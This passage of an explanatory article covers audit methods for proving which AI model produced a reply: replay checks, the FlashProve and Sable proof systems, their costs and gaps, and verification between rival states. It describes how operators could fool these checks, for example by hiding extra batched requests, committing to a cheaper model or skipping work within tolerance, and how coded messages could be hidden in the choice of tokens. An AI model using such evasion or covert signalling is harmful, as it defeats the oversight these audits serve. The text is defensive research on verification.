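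Batch size is the easiest of the five records to falsify undetected. If the supplier reports 20 requests but processed 24, the recomputed hash may not match when ordinary kernels are used. With batch-invariant kernels, the hashes match and nothing in the letter reveals the four extra requests. The extra requests can also go undetected with ordinary kernels while the model reads prompts so long that batch size has no effect.

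### Proving the answer without revealing the weights

All these checks require the model's weights, which the owner of a closed model is unlikely to share. Anthropic's FlashProve, released on 2 November 2026, is a prototype that works without sharing them. The operator first publishes a commitment, a piece of data that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each request, the operator computes a proof that these weights produce the stated output, and anyone can check the proof on an ordinary processor.

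To make such a proof, the operator expresses the whole computation as equations between integers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a competing system, explains that ordinary GPU arithmetic does not fit this form because the weights and the prompt alone do not determine a floating-point result. FlashProve therefore replaces the model with an integer version and looks up the values of functions such as exponentials in tables.

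The equations hold only modulo a prime number, so the designers have to rule out false values that also satisfy them. Modulo 31, for example, 35 is equivalent to 4, so a dishonest operator could claim that 5 × 7 is 4. Solberg's system uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and also proves limits on the size of the values, so that no total can wrap around in this way. FlashProve uses a 64-bit prime, which leaves room for much larger totals.

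Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives the main measurements, for the 400-billion-parameter model Llama 4 Maverick:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Proving speed on one H100 | About 110 tokens per second |
| Proof size for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads, 21 on one |
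| Preparation for each model | 39 minutes, valid for about 16 million requests |
| Cost per GPU compared with vLLM | About 72 times, or 94 at the heaviest load |

According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic calculated the factor of 72 by comparing the time the proofs take with the time vLLM takes to process the same texts. Reading a text takes less time per token than writing it, so the factor would be smaller for a service that mostly writes.

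The speed also depends on proving many requests together. At 110 tokens per second, a 1,024-token request takes about nine seconds on average, but Solberg notes that FlashProve reaches this speed in batches of 24, and a whole batch takes almost four minutes. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a different method that shares its name with the Llama model, reports 58.8 seconds for a single request. That is still much faster than VerInf, an earlier system that took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Anthropic's report as summarized by Infobae.

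### What a FlashProve proof covers

By default, FlashProve proves only one token, the greedy choice that follows a text of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and Solberg points out that a truncated reply would pass as complete. The bank's 1,000-token letter would fit in the window only if its prompt were 24 tokens or shorter.

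Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* explains that the commitment also has to come from someone the auditor trusts. Otherwise the supplier could commit to the cheaper model from the start and produce valid proofs of its output. The operator also computes the proof after replying, so a tampered answer could reach the customer before anyone detects it, as Exame's *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta* (2026) warns. The bank could avoid this by holding each letter until the proof arrives.

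The researchers used the proof assistant Lean to verify that the protocol is sound and hides the weights. They also wrote a slow reference checker in Lean. The verification does not cover the fast C++ checker that customers would normally use, though this checker agreed with the reference checker on every test proof.

### Integer proofs and floating-point answers

The larger problem for an audit is that ordinary services don't run the integer model. Solberg reports that FlashProve's top token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If the positions were independent, a 50-token reply would have only about a 3% chance of matching throughout at the lower rate. Anthropic's test is consistent with this: according to Ticong, none of the 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference matched the integer model's first choice at every position.

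An honest supplier running a normal GPU service would therefore fail the strict check on almost every letter. It could use FlashProve's looser setting, which accepts some tokens that are not the integer model's first choice. The auditor would then be relying on a tolerance again, this time with a cryptographic proof that the letter falls within it.

Alternatively, the supplier could serve the integer model to its customers. Solberg shows that this is practical on a GPU. His server gives each request exactly the same result whether it runs alone or in a batch. Part of the server uses floating-point circuits, which add integers exactly as long as every partial sum stays below 2²⁴, so the order of addition doesn't change the result. With one request at a time, the server generated text slightly faster than an FP8 version of the same model. With 32 at a time, it ran at 79% of the FP8 speed.

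Customers would get a somewhat worse model. On Qwen2.5-32B, perplexity rose by 8.3%, and the most likely token matched the BF16 model's at 86.3% of positions. Two Qwen3 models lost at most 1.7 percentage points on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Unlike FlashProve, *Sable* proves every token of a reply, including random sampling from an agreed seed, and handles texts of up to 16,384 tokens. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and 4,096 tokens take 92.5 seconds on one GPU. The proofs take up 106 to 477 MiB. They also gradually leak information about the weights, and an outsider could recover the weights after about 19,000 proofs, so the system is suitable only for open models.

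In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to prove the floating-point computation directly. The operator commits to the values its GPU produced, and the proof checks a random sample of small steps against known limits on rounding error. Because each step starts from the GPU's own inputs, rounding differences do not accumulate from layer to layer.

This method has two tolerances, one for rounding within each step and one for the share of the computation that may be wrong. With the default settings, an operator could skip just under half of the work in every response and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would require 2,073 samples instead of 315, and proofs would take about 6.6 times as much work. Song argues that realistic ways of saving money, such as switching models or quantizing all the weights, would make more than half of the steps wrong. The evidence so far is a preprint by one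 researcher, and its complete proofs cover small models. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B took 450 seconds on a GPU.

### Agreements between rival states

Cankaya considers a harder case than the bank's, in which two rival states have agreed to limit AI development and each wants to check the other's data centers. He cites a 2025 RAND report by Baker and colleagues, *Verifying international agreements on AI*, as an example of research on this problem.

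In the bank's case, the letter exists and someone has complained about it. A state that breaks an agreement would leave the forbidden work out of its records, and no amount of replay would find it there. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore combines random checks of records, which each side has to fix in advance, with physical monitoring, isolation from outside networks and an account of the computing resources used. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Cankaya works.)

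The two states would also have to agree on a computer to do the checking. A machine built by either side could hide a false result, so MIRI proposes repeating the computation on several different trusted systems. These systems need access to the weights and prompts, which may be state secrets. Proofs like FlashProve's would avoid the need for that access, but MIRI treats them as a tentative second option until the technology matures.

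An operator could also send coded messages by choosing between nearly tied tokens, even if inspectors monitor every network cable. Statistical checks such as *DiFR* only limit this leak, whereas an exact check leaves the operator no choice of token once the seed and setup are fixed.

The biggest gap is training, which an agreement to restrain AI development would presumably cover. Cankaya, *DiFR* and FlashProve all deal with inference. Training often uses atomic adds, so exact checks would require the states to use deterministic training software. Srivastava and colleagues reproduced training exactly on different GPUs, but only with small models, and the method needed a lot of storage.

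### Three audit methods on other chips

The methods differ in what they require of the auditor and how much they depend on the chip. Nobody has tested any of them on TPUs or analog chips, so the last column is inferred from how each method works.

| Method | What the auditor must hold | What it leaves unproved | On non-GPU hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DiFR* with a shared seed | Weights, prompt, letter, seed, sampling code and examples of honest runs | Any change smaller than honest variation | Should work after new honest runs on that chip |
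| Exact recomputation | Weights, prompt, letter, sampling settings, the five records, and a matching chip or emulator | Unreported work, and differences between setups that round identically | Needs repeatable arithmetic and either the same chip or a new emulator |
| FlashProve | Trusted commitment, prompt, letter and proof | Tokens not checked, how the text was generated, and which chip ran the model | Does not depend on the chip, but the chip must serve the integer model exactly |

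If the bank's supplier used TPUs, the auditor could start with *DiFR*, because he would need only examples of honest TPU output, not a description of the chip's arithmetic. Exact recomputation would require the same kind of TPU or an emulator that does not yet exist. Hardware that signs a record of what it ran could be an alternative to replay, but Song notes that this works only on certain GPUs, not on TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

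A chip that schedules every operation in advance could make exact checks easier, because one archived program would replace several of Cankaya's records. FlashProve's integer model should give the same results on any digital chip that handles integers of the required size.

Neither exact method would work on an analog chip, because noise changes the results from run to run. An auditor could still use *DiFR*, but the tolerance would have to be wide enough to allow for the noise. The chips of Feng and colleagues had errors equivalent to 15% in each weight, and on chips that noisy, a switch to 4-bit weights might well go undetected.
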